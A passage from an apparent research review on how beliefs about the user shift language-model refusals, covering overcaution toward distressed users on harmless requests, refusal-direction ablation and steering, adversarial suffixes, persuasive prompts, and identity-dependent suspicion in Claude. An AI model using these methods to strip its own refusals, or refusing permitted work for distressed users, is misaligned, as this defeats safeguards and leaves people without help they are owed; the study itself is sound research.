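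Lasnier and colleagues trained a single set of vectors on conversations covering three reasons to trust someone: competence, good intentions and honesty. The results therefore don't show whether doubts about a user's intentions affect refusal more than doubts about their competence. Training separate vectors for each reason would be a fairly easy extension.

A model that is less suspicious of a user may also help more, even if it refuses just as often. Zhong and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 borderline requests under 280 different stated identities. Claude refused famous people in AI outright about as often as it refused the general public. But when the stated user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than for the average member of the public and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. For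 Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising AI, it was suspicious 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often.

Those are among the most extreme results from a long list of names, so they probably overstate the typical effect. Repeating the experiment with another model, GLM-5.2, showed no significant differences in suspicion between individuals. Still, measuring only refusal rates would have missed the pattern in Claude.

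### Distress, age and expertise

Most of the evidence on other beliefs about the user comes from studies that either change the prompt, or edit the belief but measure something other than refusal.

A user's expression of distress can make a model less helpful with harmless requests. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a first-person statement of distress before otherwise unchanged requests. The share of harmless requests that got no substantive answer rose from 5.7% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 18.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 192 requests. If so, the rise in Llama is only six requests and could easily be chance.

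The count includes answers that only comfort the user and ignore the question. The model might give such an answer because it believes the user is fragile, or it might just be responding to the most emotional sentence in the prompt. Miao and colleagues edited activations to counter the shift in features related to refusal, not to change a belief about the user. This undid about a quarter of the increase in Qwen.

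Some models also refuse people who disclose suicidal thoughts without asking for anything harmful. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on about 3,200 social media posts that expressed such thoughts or mentioned self-harm. Phi-4-mini refused or otherwise failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B did so with 10% to 19%. Most of the other models rarely did. The models engaged more when they were told explicitly what kind of disclosure a post contained, so information about a user's vulnerability doesn't always increase refusal. However, their answers were not reliably safer when they engaged more.

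Even when a model has been told that the user is young, the wording of a request can greatly affect whether the answer is suitable. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six models that the user was a teenager. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to 43 requests about topics such as alcohol, e-cigarettes and sex. But when the teenager asked for films or television series, 80% of its answers were unsuitable, often because it recommended titles with adult ratings.

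The researchers then replaced one word, so that "a good movie" became "an explicit movie". Unsuitable answers fell by 15 to 57 points in five of the six models, largely because those models refused more often. In the sixth, Gemini-3-Flash, unsuitable answers rose by 57 to 60 points. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an explicit film is a different request, so more refusals are not surprising. But the models had the user's age in both cases, and in most of them that information alone did not prevent unsuitable recommendations. The comparison doesn't show how much age contributed, because the user was always a teenager and an adult who asked for an explicit film might also have been refused.

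The model's belief about the user's expertise seems an obvious one to test, since a toxicologist has better reasons than most people to ask about poisons. Researchers have edited this belief, but not to study refusal. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a vector from statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Adding it made the answers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B harder to read, and subtracting it made them simpler. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* reports that steering Llama-2-13B-chat towards representing the user as educated made it give up correct answers to arithmetic problems when the user objected.

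Neither result shows whether a model would answer dangerous questions more often if they came from an expert. It might, because experts have legitimate uses for the information, or it might be more cautious, because an expert is better able to put a harmful answer into practice.

The vector that Fuentes and Mueller built might not be the right tool for finding out. They also used it in a task where the model reads a CV and decides whether to hire the applicant. Adding the vector raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. The applicant is not the user, so the vector may represent the competence of whoever the text is about. If it changed how often the model refused questions about poisons, the model might see the user as an expert, or it might only see the question as a professional one.

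## How does user information move activations along the refusal direction?

If a user's stated job or purpose changes whether a model helps, the activations should differ before the model writes anything. For the same request, they should lie further along the refusal direction when the model refuses than when it helps. This is easy to measure, but nobody seems to have published measurements for stated jobs, purposes or authorizations. The closest evidence concerns users in distress, where the shift along the refusal direction is too small to explain the extra refusals. The steering results on Llama 2 are also puzzling, because a selfishness vector that closely resembles a refusal vector changed refusals more than the refusal vector did.

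### What the refusal direction controls

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and edited the models in two ways:

- **Removing it.** They projected the direction out of every token's activation at every layer, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. The edit has to cover all layers because each layer adds to the activation, so a later layer could put the component back.
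- **Adding it.** They added the direction to every token at a single layer, and the models refused even harmless requests.

An activation's position along this direction therefore causally affects whether the model refuses. A description of the user that moves the activation far enough should change the model's answer.

### More than one direction

Later work found that refusal can also change without an edit along this direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) started from a random vector instead of comparing average activations. They trained the vector until adding it caused refusals, and removing it prevented refusals but left answers to harmless requests unchanged.

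They then trained several such vectors at right angles to one another, so that any mixture with non-negative weights would also control refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

The mixtures form a *cone*. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. But larger cones contained more weak directions.

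Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because a model's layers transform activations in ways that don't preserve angles. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, the activations in later layers also moved along another direction at right angles to it. They therefore trained further directions that did not affect one another in this way. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these together reduced refusals more than removing one, and removing four or more reduced them more than removing the standard direction.

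They also showed that text added to a request can move activations along one of these independent directions. In principle, a description of the user could do the same and change refusals without moving activations along the standard direction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gives some reason to keep using a single direction. It computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing harmful requests or requests the model can't fulfil. The directions differ, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affects how the model words its refusal.

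The layer matters too, because refusal develops in stages, as in the account Zhong and Li use, and seems to appear at different layers for different requests. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded from earlier layers of Llama 2 without steering it, the best single layer answered 40 of the 100 requests, about as many as normal decoding. But 55 requests got an answer from at least one layer after the thirteenth. A measurement at one layer could therefore miss a shift that matters at another.

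### How to measure the shift

The measurement compares the same request with and without a description of the user:

Δ = (h_with − h_without)·r

Here r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and both activations come from the same layer and token. A positive Δ means the description moved the activation toward refusal.

Suppose the lock question alone has h·r = 5.0, and adding the sentence about the apprenticeship lowers this to 4.2, so Δ = −0.8. How much this matters depends on how much ordinary requests vary along r. If their standard deviation is 4, the shift is 0.2 standard deviations and probably makes little difference, but if the standard deviation is 0.4, the shift is two standard deviations and could easily turn a refusal into an answer.

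Researchers usually measure the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model generates its first word, but the best position varies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last for Llama-3.1-8B. It measures the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction instead of h·r. The cosine is less suited to comparing users because it divides h·r by the length of h. If a description makes the activation longer, the cosine falls even when the position along r stays the same.

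Adding text can produce a large shift. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a string that an algorithm had optimised to prevent refusals. Adding it to the end of a harmful request greatly reduced the last token's activation along the refusal direction, while random suffixes of the same length had no such effect. But a string optimised in this way is a poor guide to what a sentence about being a nurse would do.

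Holmov and colleagues used an intent axis to predict refusals, but their results don't show how user information moves activations along the refusal direction. The intent axis is a different direction, and no request was repeated with different information about the user.

### A small shift for users in distress

Miao and colleagues did measure Δ for a first-person statement of distress, in the experiment where distress made Qwen3-8B fail to answer many more harmless requests. They took activations from the last token of the prompt, at the layer where a probe best separated refused from answered requests.

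They also measured how strongly the model favoured opening its answer with a refusal word:

M = ln(probability of a refusal word / probability of a compliance word)

An increase of 1 in M multiplies the odds of a refusal word, relative to a compliance word, by about 2.7.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 22 | 25 |
| Shift on harmless requests, in standard deviations | +0.16 | +0.21 |
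| Shift on harmful requests, in standard deviations | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Change in harmless requests left unanswered | +3.1 points | +17.2 points |
| Change in M from the distress statement | +0.73 | +3.23 |
| Change in M from steering by one standard deviation toward refusal | +0.63 | +0.41 |

Activations on harmless requests shifted toward refusal in both models, as expected. The shift was almost the same size in both, but the increase in unanswered requests was more than five times as large in Qwen.

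We can roughly estimate how much the shift contributed from the last row of the table. In Qwen, steering by a full standard deviation raised M by 0.41, so a shift of 0.21 standard deviations should raise it by about 0.21 × 0.41 = 0.09. The distress statement raised it by 3.23. In Llama, the shift should raise M by about 0.10, and the statement raised it by 0.73. On this estimate, movement along the refusal direction explains roughly 3% of the change in Qwen and 14% in Llama. The estimate assumes that the effect of steering is proportional to its size, and it covers only one token in one layer.

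A direct test gave a similar result. The researchers left the distress statement in the prompt and pushed the activation back along the refusal direction. M fell only from 3.23 to 3.18 in Qwen and from 0.73 to 0.71 in Llama. The share of unanswered requests did not change in Llama and fell from 22.9% to 20.3% in Qwen. However, a control edit based on randomly chosen features also lowered Qwen's share, to 21.4%, so little of this drop is specific to refusal.

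Distress therefore seems to affect answers mostly through something other than this direction. Alternatively, the direction may have been a poor one. Miao and colleagues took it from the weights of a probe, and such a direction may be better at predicting refusal than at controlling it. Steering Llama a full standard deviation toward refusal raised the share of harmless requests it left unanswered from 18.2% to 22.9%, compared with 19.8% for a random direction. The same steering did not change the share in Qwen. Arditi and colleagues' method selects a direction for its effect on refusal, and a direction chosen that way might have shown a larger shift.

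It is also unclear how far this result applies to other information about the user. Distress may lead a model to comfort the user instead of answering, whereas a claim to be a licensed locksmith bears directly on whether the request is legitimate. The locksmith's claim might well move the activation further along the refusal direction. It would be easy to repeat the measurement with stated professions, using irrelevant descriptions of equal length as a control.

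### A selfish vector that resembles refusal

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared their steering vectors for user personas with their refusal vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 13B chat. The cosine similarity was 0.88 for the selfish user, 0.76 for the power-seeking user and 0.74 for the unlawful user. They found that the model tended to answer more often when they subtracted vectors more similar to the refusal vector, and concluded that this geometric similarity can predict a persona's effect.

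The prediction fails for the refusal vector, even though its cosine similarity with itself is 1. Subtracting it gave only 3 more answers than the baseline of 39, while subtracting the selfish vector gave 14 more. The prediction also fails for the other two vectors. The power-seeking vector was slightly more similar to refusal than the unlawful one, but subtracting it gave 3 more answers, while subtracting the unlawful vector gave 9 more.

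To see what is strange about the selfish vector, we can split it into a part along the refusal vector and a part at right angles to it. If both vectors have length 1:

selfish = 0.88 × refusal + 0.47 × remainder

The 0.47 comes from Pythagoras' theorem, since √(1 − 0.88²) ≈ 0.47. The remainder is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the refusal vector.

If the effects of the two parts add up, subtracting 0.88 of the refusal vector should give about 2.6 extra answers, since subtracting all of it gave 3. The other 11.4 would have to come from the remainder. The remainder is the smaller part of the vector, but it would then account for about four fifths of the effect and be eight times as effective per unit of length as the refusal vector.

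Chance could explain part of this puzzle, because the 11-point difference between the results of subtracting the two vectors is within the margin of error for 100 requests. The evidence for a real difference is slightly stronger if we also count the results of adding the vectors. Switching from adding to subtracting raised the number of answers by 30 for the selfish vector and by 10 for the refusal vector. If we treat the four rates as independent, the 95% interval for this 20-point difference is about 2 to 38 points.

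If the difference is real, there are several ways to explain it.

**The selfish vector may be longer.** The cosine compares only directions, but the steering vectors may also differ in length, and the paper doesn't report their lengths. For the part along the refusal vector to produce all 14 extra answers, the selfish vector would have to be about 14 / (0.88 × 3) ≈ 5.3 times as long as the refusal vector. Using the results from both adding and subtracting, it would have to be about 3.4 times as long. That is possible, but it is a large difference for two vectors built by the same method.

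**The remainder of the vector may cause most of the effect on refusal.** It might represent a user with bad motives and make the request seem more harmful, or it might change the assistant's own character. A vector can affect refusal without being closely aligned with the refusal direction. Zhong and Li cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals from 97% to 2% with an assistant-persona vector whose cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18.

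The cosine similarity between the selfish and refusal vectors may come from the format of the questions. If the format left a "Yes" component in every vector, that component alone would make the two vectors similar.

There is good evidence for some effect of this kind. Vectors for which "Yes" was the fitting answer resembled one another regardless of topic, and strongly so at layer 13, where the researchers steered. The vectors for refusing and fulfilling requests should point in opposite directions, but they were very similar in the early layers and did not become opposites later. The cosine between persona vectors and the refusal vector averaged 0.59, so a high cosine is not unusual in this set.

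A simple calculation suggests that "Yes" probably doesn't explain all of the similarity. Suppose each vector has length 1 and consists of a shared "Yes" part and a part for its meaning, at right angles to each other. If the shared part accounts for the whole average cosine of 0.59, the meanings contribute the remaining 0.88 − 0.59 = 0.29 of the selfish vector's cosine with refusal. On these assumptions, the cosine between the meanings alone would be 0.29 / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.71, so the selfish vector would still be quite similar to refusal without the "Yes" part. Among vectors with the same "Yes" answer, those that encourage refusal also began to separate from the others in the middle layers, which is consistent with this result.

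The "Yes" explanation also conflicts with the idea that the selfish vector is much longer. If it were 5.3 times as long as the refusal vector, a "Yes" part no longer than the refusal vector could contribute at most 1 / 5.3 ≈ 0.19 to the cosine. Both explanations can be partly true, but at most one can be the main explanation.

How meaningful a cosine of 0.88 is depends on how many dimensions the model uses. Two random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, but a model may use only a few of those dimensions at a given token, which makes high cosines more likely by chance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined the token just before the answer in four newer models and found that the activations varied in effectively 8 to 15 dimensions. In the three models for which the paper gives a chance level, 5%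 of unrelated directions would have a cosine above a threshold of 0.41 to 0.51, depending on the model. The selfish vector is well above that range, but the average of 0.59 is only a little above it. This comparison is loose because Ghandeharioun and colleagues used another model and took their vectors from the tokens of a multiple-choice answer.

The biggest problem may be the refusal vector itself, which was weak at controlling refusals directly. A user vector could closely resemble it and still do little to move activations along the direction that Arditi and colleagues' method would have found. Nobody seems to have reported the cosine similarity between the selfish vector and that direction.

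### A test that would decide

The way to separate these explanations is to project the refusal direction out of the user vector and steer again. If v is the user vector and r is a refusal direction of length 1, the two parts are:

- along refusal: (v·r)r
- remainder: v − (v·r)r

Researchers would steer the model on the same requests with the full user vector, with only its component along the refusal direction, and with only the remainder. If user information works through the refusal direction, that component should produce most of the full vector's effect and the remainder little of it. If the remainder produces most of the effect, something else about the represented user matters.

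If the selfish vector's cosine with r were 0.88, removing its component along r would leave a remainder about half as long as the original, which might have less effect simply because it is smaller. The test should therefore include a remainder rescaled to full length, with random vectors of both lengths as controls. The refusal direction should come from refused and answered requests, not from "Yes" and "No" answers. Researchers could remove the "Yes" part from the user vector by rewording half of the questions so that "No" fits the persona.

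In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) ran a version of this test that varied the form of a request. They gave Qwen3.5-VL-27B harmful claims, such as stereotypes, as statements, as questions, and as questions followed by "Yes". The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions, although an affirmed question makes the same claim as the statement.

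The researchers selected 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but neither version of the question. Replacing the affirmed question's activations at one layer with those from the statement restored refusal in 12 of them. A steering vector from the same analysis restored refusal in 11, but in only 1 after the researchers projected the refusal direction out of it. The vector's effect in these 13 cases therefore depended almost entirely on the refusal direction. This shows that the test can produce a clear result, though not what the result would be for a user vector.

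A remainder that kept its effect would still leave one question open. As Wollschläger and colleagues showed, a change at right angles to the refusal direction in one layer can move the activation along that direction in a later one. Projecting the direction out of all the later activations wouldn't help, because the model would then stop refusing anyway. Instead, researchers could hold the position along r at the value it had without steering:

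new h = h − (h·r)r + (h₀·r)r

Here h₀ is the activation at the same token and layer in the unsteered model. The edit fixes the activation's position along r and lets everything else about it change. If steering toward a selfish user still increased refusals, the effect would not depend on the refusal direction r. If the increase disappeared, the user vector would be acting through r, even though the two started at right angles.

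The same edit would work for stated identities. Researchers could describe the user as a locksmith or a burglar, set h·r back to its value for the request alone, and measure how much of the difference in refusals remained.

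## Does user information change the judgment of harm or only the decision to refuse?

A model's activations can move toward refusal for more than one reason. A model might refuse the burglar's question about locks because it judges the question more dangerous when a burglar asks it. Or it might judge the question equally dangerous whoever asks, but be less willing to answer a burglar. Nobody seems to have measured both a model's judgment of harm and its refusals while changing only the user. The indirect evidence from edited and recognised users slightly favors a changed judgment, but research on other influences shows that refusals can change while the judgment stays the same.

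### What each hypothesis predicts

We can treat the decision as a comparison between two numbers. The model refuses when

H(request, user) > T(user)

Here H is how harmful the model takes the request to be, and T is how much harm it tolerates before refusing. On the *judgment hypothesis*, information about the user changes H. On the *decision hypothesis*, H depends only on the request, and the user changes T. The ratings in this table are invented:

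| Measurement | Judgment hypothesis | Decision hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rating of the lock question, 1 to 10 | apprentice 3, burglar 7 | 5 for both |
| Threshold for refusing | 5 for both | apprentice 6, burglar 4 |
| Activation along the harmfulness direction | higher for the burglar | same for both |
| Activation along the refusal direction | higher for the burglar | higher for the burglar |
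| Refusal rate | higher for the burglar | higher for the burglar |

So neither refusal rates nor the refusal direction can distinguish the hypotheses. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes the same problem for encoded harmful requests, where a model may fail to represent the harm or may represent it without acting on it. Fixing the first failure requires more or better safety data, while fixing the second requires changing how the model uses what it already represents.

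A judgment of harm can rightly change with the user. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), annotators identified instructions that are risky only for users with a particular profile. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates how likely an answer is to harm a given user, and its highest rating covers advising someone with no income to take on major debt. These examples concern harm to the user, whereas the burglar might harm somebody else, but who the user is matters in both cases. Anyone who asks a model for a harm rating should therefore specify whether to rate the request in general or the consequences of answering this particular user.

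### How to separate harmfulness from refusal

Zhao and colleagues noted that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacks the markers that close the user's turn. This suggested that the decision to refuse may form at those markers, after the model has read the whole request. So they compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the prompt.

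At each token, Zhao and colleagues located one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and another of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests the model had answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests it had refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model refused them.

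Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse them, as adding the refusal direction does. To tell the two apart, the researchers needed a task in which they would have different effects. They appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues summarise the typical results like this:

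| Request | Without steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness column is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects what the model reports about harm. The refusal column is harder to interpret. If the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, adding it to a harmful request should have left the answer at "Certainly". The answer changed to "No", so the direction seems to encourage the word "No" whatever the question. If so, the "No" for the cake doesn't show that the model still judged the cake harmless, because the push toward "No" could hide an increase in judged harm.

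A reader also noted that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work fairly shallowly, by producing words that mean refusal, and that the context determines which words it produces. A numerical harm rating would avoid most of this problem.

The method has already produced some evidence for the decision hypothesis, though for persuasion rather than user identity. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful prompts that Qwen2 had answered because of their persuasive wording. A classifier based on the model's own harmfulness clusters still labelled 75% of them as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, labelled only 17.8% as harmful. In most of these cases, Qwen2 answered even though its activations looked like those for harmful requests. A user's claim to have a good reason for asking might have a similar effect,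 but these prompts don't isolate the effect of claims about the user.

### Does the separation hold in other models?

Reblitz-Richardson repeated parts of this work on newer models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the average activations on harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. The cosine between that direction and the refusal direction was 0.16, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 for Llama 2.

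Both low cosines are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare directions taken from different tokens. A model may represent the same information differently at the end of the instruction and at the end of the prompt. When Reblitz-Richardson took both directions from the instruction token in GPT-OSS, the cosine was 0.977. But the two directions were computed from heavily overlapping examples, so this high cosine is not very informative either. The case for two separate quantities therefore depends mainly on the effects of steering along each direction.

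The steering results were mixed. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers about whether something was harmful and, in a first test, 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. A second test on Llama matched the steering strength to that of a random direction. In that test, the harmfulness direction reversed none of the answers and pushed them slightly toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

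This failure matters for research on users because Holmov and colleagues used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, when they lowered refusals by editing the user's inferred intent. An obvious next step would be to measure whether their edit moves activations along the harmfulness direction, but researchers would first need to find a direction that reliably changes harm judgments in that model.

### Refusal may depend on more than harm

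The comparison of H with T also assumes that the model refuses because of harm rather than some other moral quality of the request. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, by copying part of the activation from one to the other. One version copied only the part along the harmfulness direction, while another copied the part within a set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson then measured what share of the full difference in the refusal reading each copy reproduced.

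In OLMo-3-7B, copying the harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the difference in refusal. Copying the broader moral directions reproduced no more than about 27%, no matter how many were copied, though it reproduced up to 66% of the difference in the model's moral judgments. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the moral directions reproduced 85% of the difference in refusal, compared with 59% for the harmfulness direction alone.

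If this is right, a user's selfishness could make Llama more likely to refuse without making the request seem more harmful, because selfishness is itself morally relevant. That would not fit either hypothesis well. But the experiment varied the requests, not the users, and the OLMo results come from only 42 pairs. OLMo also refused only about 17% of even the most harmful requests in a separate test, so the readings inside the model may not predict its behaviour well.

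### Refusals that change while the harm reading does not

The decision hypothesis requires that a model's refusals can change while its judgment of harm stays the same. There are now several examples of this, but none involve users.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines models that refuse less after fine-tuning on harmless data. A probe trained before the fine-tuning separated harmful from harmless requests about as well afterward at the end of the request, but kept only 38% of its original separation at the end of the prompt. The result at the end of the request also held for matched safe and unsafe prompts, where differences in style or length are less likely to reveal which prompts are unsafe.

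Models may also refuse less when they carry out a request through a software tool instead of answering in conversation. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmful requests were only modestly harder to distinguish from harmless ones in the tool setting. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about languages with little training data. However, the second paper builds its "harmfulness direction" the way Arditi and colleagues built their refusal direction, so the two directions may not be distinct despite their different names.

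These results make the decision hypothesis plausible, but they don't show that user information works in the same way. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and a tool changes the form of its output, whereas a description of the user adds evidence about the request, which could reasonably change the model's judgment of harm. Some other influences change that judgment too. *HARC* (2026) describes attacks that suppress both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction before the model answers.

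### Does an edited user make the request seem more innocent?

The most direct evidence for the judgment hypothesis comes from the steering experiment on Llama 2. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes, in which a model describes one of its own activations in words:

1. They gave Llama a request and added or subtracted the selfish vector at layer 13.
2. They took the activation of the last token at the same layer.
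3. They inserted this activation into a new prompt, which asked the model to describe the request or the user's motivation for it.
4. They read the description that Llama generated.

Subtracting the selfish vector made Llama's descriptions of the requests charitable. Llama described a request for misinformation about a current event as a fictional study to encourage critical thinking, and a request for ways to make a loud noise as a relaxing DIY project. It described a question about selling products similar to popular brands as an attempt to avoid plagiarism. Adding the vector made Llama more likely to describe bad motives.

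In the example printed in full, however, adding the vector produced something closer to a refusal to advise on harmful activities such as hate speech, which the question about brands did not mention. It did not produce a harsher description of the question. Here the vector may have affected the decision to refuse more than the interpretation of the request.

The researchers also inserted the activations into a prompt ending "The user's motives for asking this question are" and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word:

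motive score = (p_good − p_bad) / (p_good + p_bad)

They subtracted the score without steering from the score with steering. For example, if steering gives "good" a probability of 0.03 and "bad" 0.01, the score is 0.5. If both have a probability of 0.02 without steering, the score without steering is 0, so steering has raised it by 0.5. The score was higher when they subtracted the selfish vector than when they added it, as the judgment hypothesis predicts.

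All these readings face a serious objection. For the descriptions, the researchers changed and extracted the activation at the same layer, so they asked Llama to describe only the original activation plus or minus the vector. No later layer had used the vector to reinterpret the request. If the vector encodes "selfish person", a description of the combined activation may mention bad motives just because the vector is in it.

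One of the paper's own tests shows that the selfish vector can produce a suspicious or charitable description even when there is no request for the model to reinterpret. The test applied the vector to the neutral words "They are likely to". Llama wrote that "they" were likely to try to sell something or ask for personal information when the vector was added, and that "they" would ask for permission when it was subtracted.

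Reading a later layer doesn't remove the problem, because each layer adds to the existing activation and the vector remains in the sum. But we can subtract its direct contribution. If h is the activation at a later layer without steering, h′ is the activation with steering, αv is the vector that researchers added and d is a harmfulness direction of length 1, then:

(h′ − h)·d = αv·d + response of the later layers

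Suppose steering lowers the reading along d by 2.0, and the vector itself accounts for 1.8 of that drop, leaving only 0.2 for the model's own response. A large response would be much better evidence that the model's judgment of the request had changed. Reading the activations with the coffee vector would also help, because if the descriptions became more or less charitable there too, the change would be hard to attribute to the user's morals.

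The Patchscopes results only weakly support the judgment hypothesis. They show that the vector contains something the model can describe as good or bad motives, but they don't show that this content caused the change in Llama's refusals.

### Suspicion of recognised users

The evidence from Claude avoids this problem because it does not involve editing activations. Zhong and colleagues changed only the user's stated identity and recorded Claude Sonnet 5's suspicion and help separately from its refusals.

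The 280 identities, which Claude received through Claude Code, formed four groups of 70:

- famous people in AI
- unknown people with the same employers as the famous ones
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary members of the US public

The unknown AI employees had names from the general-public group, so comparing these two groups isolates the effect of the employer. Comparing the famous and unknown AI groups isolates the effect of the model recognizing the person.

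A separate model classified Claude's answers to the borderline requests without seeing who the user was. It labeled an answer a refusal only if the answer gave no help, and substantive help if the user got what they asked for. It labeled an answer suspicious if the answer withheld the benefit of the doubt, for example by questioning the user's motive or demanding a justification. All refusals also counted as suspicious. One of the researchers classified 25 answers blind and agreed with the model on 96% of them for refusal and 92% for each of the other two labels.

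Claude refused famous AI figures about as often as it refused members of the general public, but it was less suspicious of some, such as Amanda Askell, and more suspicious of others, such as Emily Bender. After the researchers removed sampling noise, the standard deviation of suspicion between people was 3.4 to 3.7 points among famous AI figures and 1.0 among the general public. The standard deviation of refusal differed much less between the groups, at 2.1 to 2.5 points among famous AI figures and 1.8 among the general public.

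The results for Askell also depended on the e-mail address. Claude was 11 points less suspicious with an address she had published, but only 3.3 points less with one the researchers had constructed from her name and employer. Sampling noise in one person's average was about 2.8 points, so the smaller effect could easily be chance. The published address may be a stronger cue because it appeared in the training data, but the gap between the two effects is only about twice its standard error.

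These results seem to fit the judgment hypothesis. Claude appeared to interpret some people's intentions more favourably even though the requests were the same. If only the threshold for refusing had changed, refusals would probably have changed too, but on average they hardly did.

But a model decides how to answer as well as whether to refuse. Claude might judge a request equally risky no matter who sends it and still give a trusted person a fuller answer with fewer questions. The researchers measured suspicion from the answer, so they can't tell whether Claude judged the request differently or was only more polite about it. The results are evidence against a version of the decision hypothesis in which the user affects only refusal, but they don't rule out one in which the user affects how much help the model chooses to give.

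### Does the reasoning reveal a changed judgment?

Claude's reasoning mentioned who the user was in under 1% of the trials that Zhong and colleagues checked, and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. A statement such as "this user works on AI safety, so the request is probably harmless" would have clearly supported the judgment hypothesis.

These percentages count trials without any reasoning as trials without a mention. On the borderline requests, Claude reasoned in only 19% of trials with ordinary users, so there was often no reasoning to check. It reasoned about 10 percentage points more often for famous AI figures, and in 51% of trials for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The researchers also saw only summaries of Claude's reasoning. The lack of an explicit judgment is therefore weak evidence that Claude didn't make one.

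Stating the user's expertise had a more visible effect. Zhong and colleagues invented 32 employees of leading AI companies and varied only the description of their work, which included routing requests to models, capability benchmarks, and testing Claude for misaligned behaviour. For some of these users, Claude mentioned in its reasoning who they were in 25% of responses and the possibility of an evaluation in 48%.

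This comparison measured how confident Claude was that it would act as it had predicted. When users said they worked on testing for misalignment, its confidence fell by 3.8 points on average, but by only 1.7 points when the researchers turned reasoning off. Without reasoning, the effect of famous AI identities kept 80% to 83% of its size. The effect of a stated job therefore seems to depend more on explicit reasoning than the effect of a recognised name does. If the same is true for borderline requests, which nobody seems to have tested, we might be able to see a changed judgment in the model's reasoning when a user states a profession, but not when the model recognises a name.

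In a model that reasons before answering, an explicit judgment about harm can change whether it refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into GPT-OSS's reasoning that presented harmful requests as legitimate, the model answered 6 of 10 requests it had previously refused (5 of 10 when the test was repeated). When the arguments presented harmless requests as harmful, the model refused in all 7 cases. Because the researchers supplied these judgments, the test doesn't show that information about the user would lead the model to form them.

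Zhong and colleagues found that differences in suspicion between individuals were no longer significant in GLM-5.2. Famous AI figures as a group still got slightly less suspicion and more substantive help, with little change in refusals. This matches the pattern in Claude and gives the judgment hypothesis a little more support. Apart from the model, the setup also differed, as GLM-5.2 received the identity in a plain system prompt instead of through Claude Code and always reasoned before answering.

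### Harm ratings with and without a claimed identity

The simplest test would be to ask a model to rate how harmful a request is, with and without a claim such as "I'm a locksmith", and compare the ratings with its refusals. No published study seems to have done exactly this.

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to answering this question by placing the same query in different contexts. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the benchmark, it pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries with one safe and one unsafe context. Around 21 people judged each combination. Seven language models also judged them, in one version by giving a score from 1 to 10. These scores could show how much context changes a model's rating of the same query. But a context can include much more than who the user is, and the benchmark compares the scores with human judgments of safety without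 testing whether the same model would refuse.

Kumar and colleagues report the closest results on users. An exploitative history made three of their models infer bad intent more often, which supports the first half of the judgment hypothesis. However, the model that inferred bad intent most often did not become less helpful with malicious requests. Intent is also not quite the same as harm, since a well-meaning user can ask for something dangerous.

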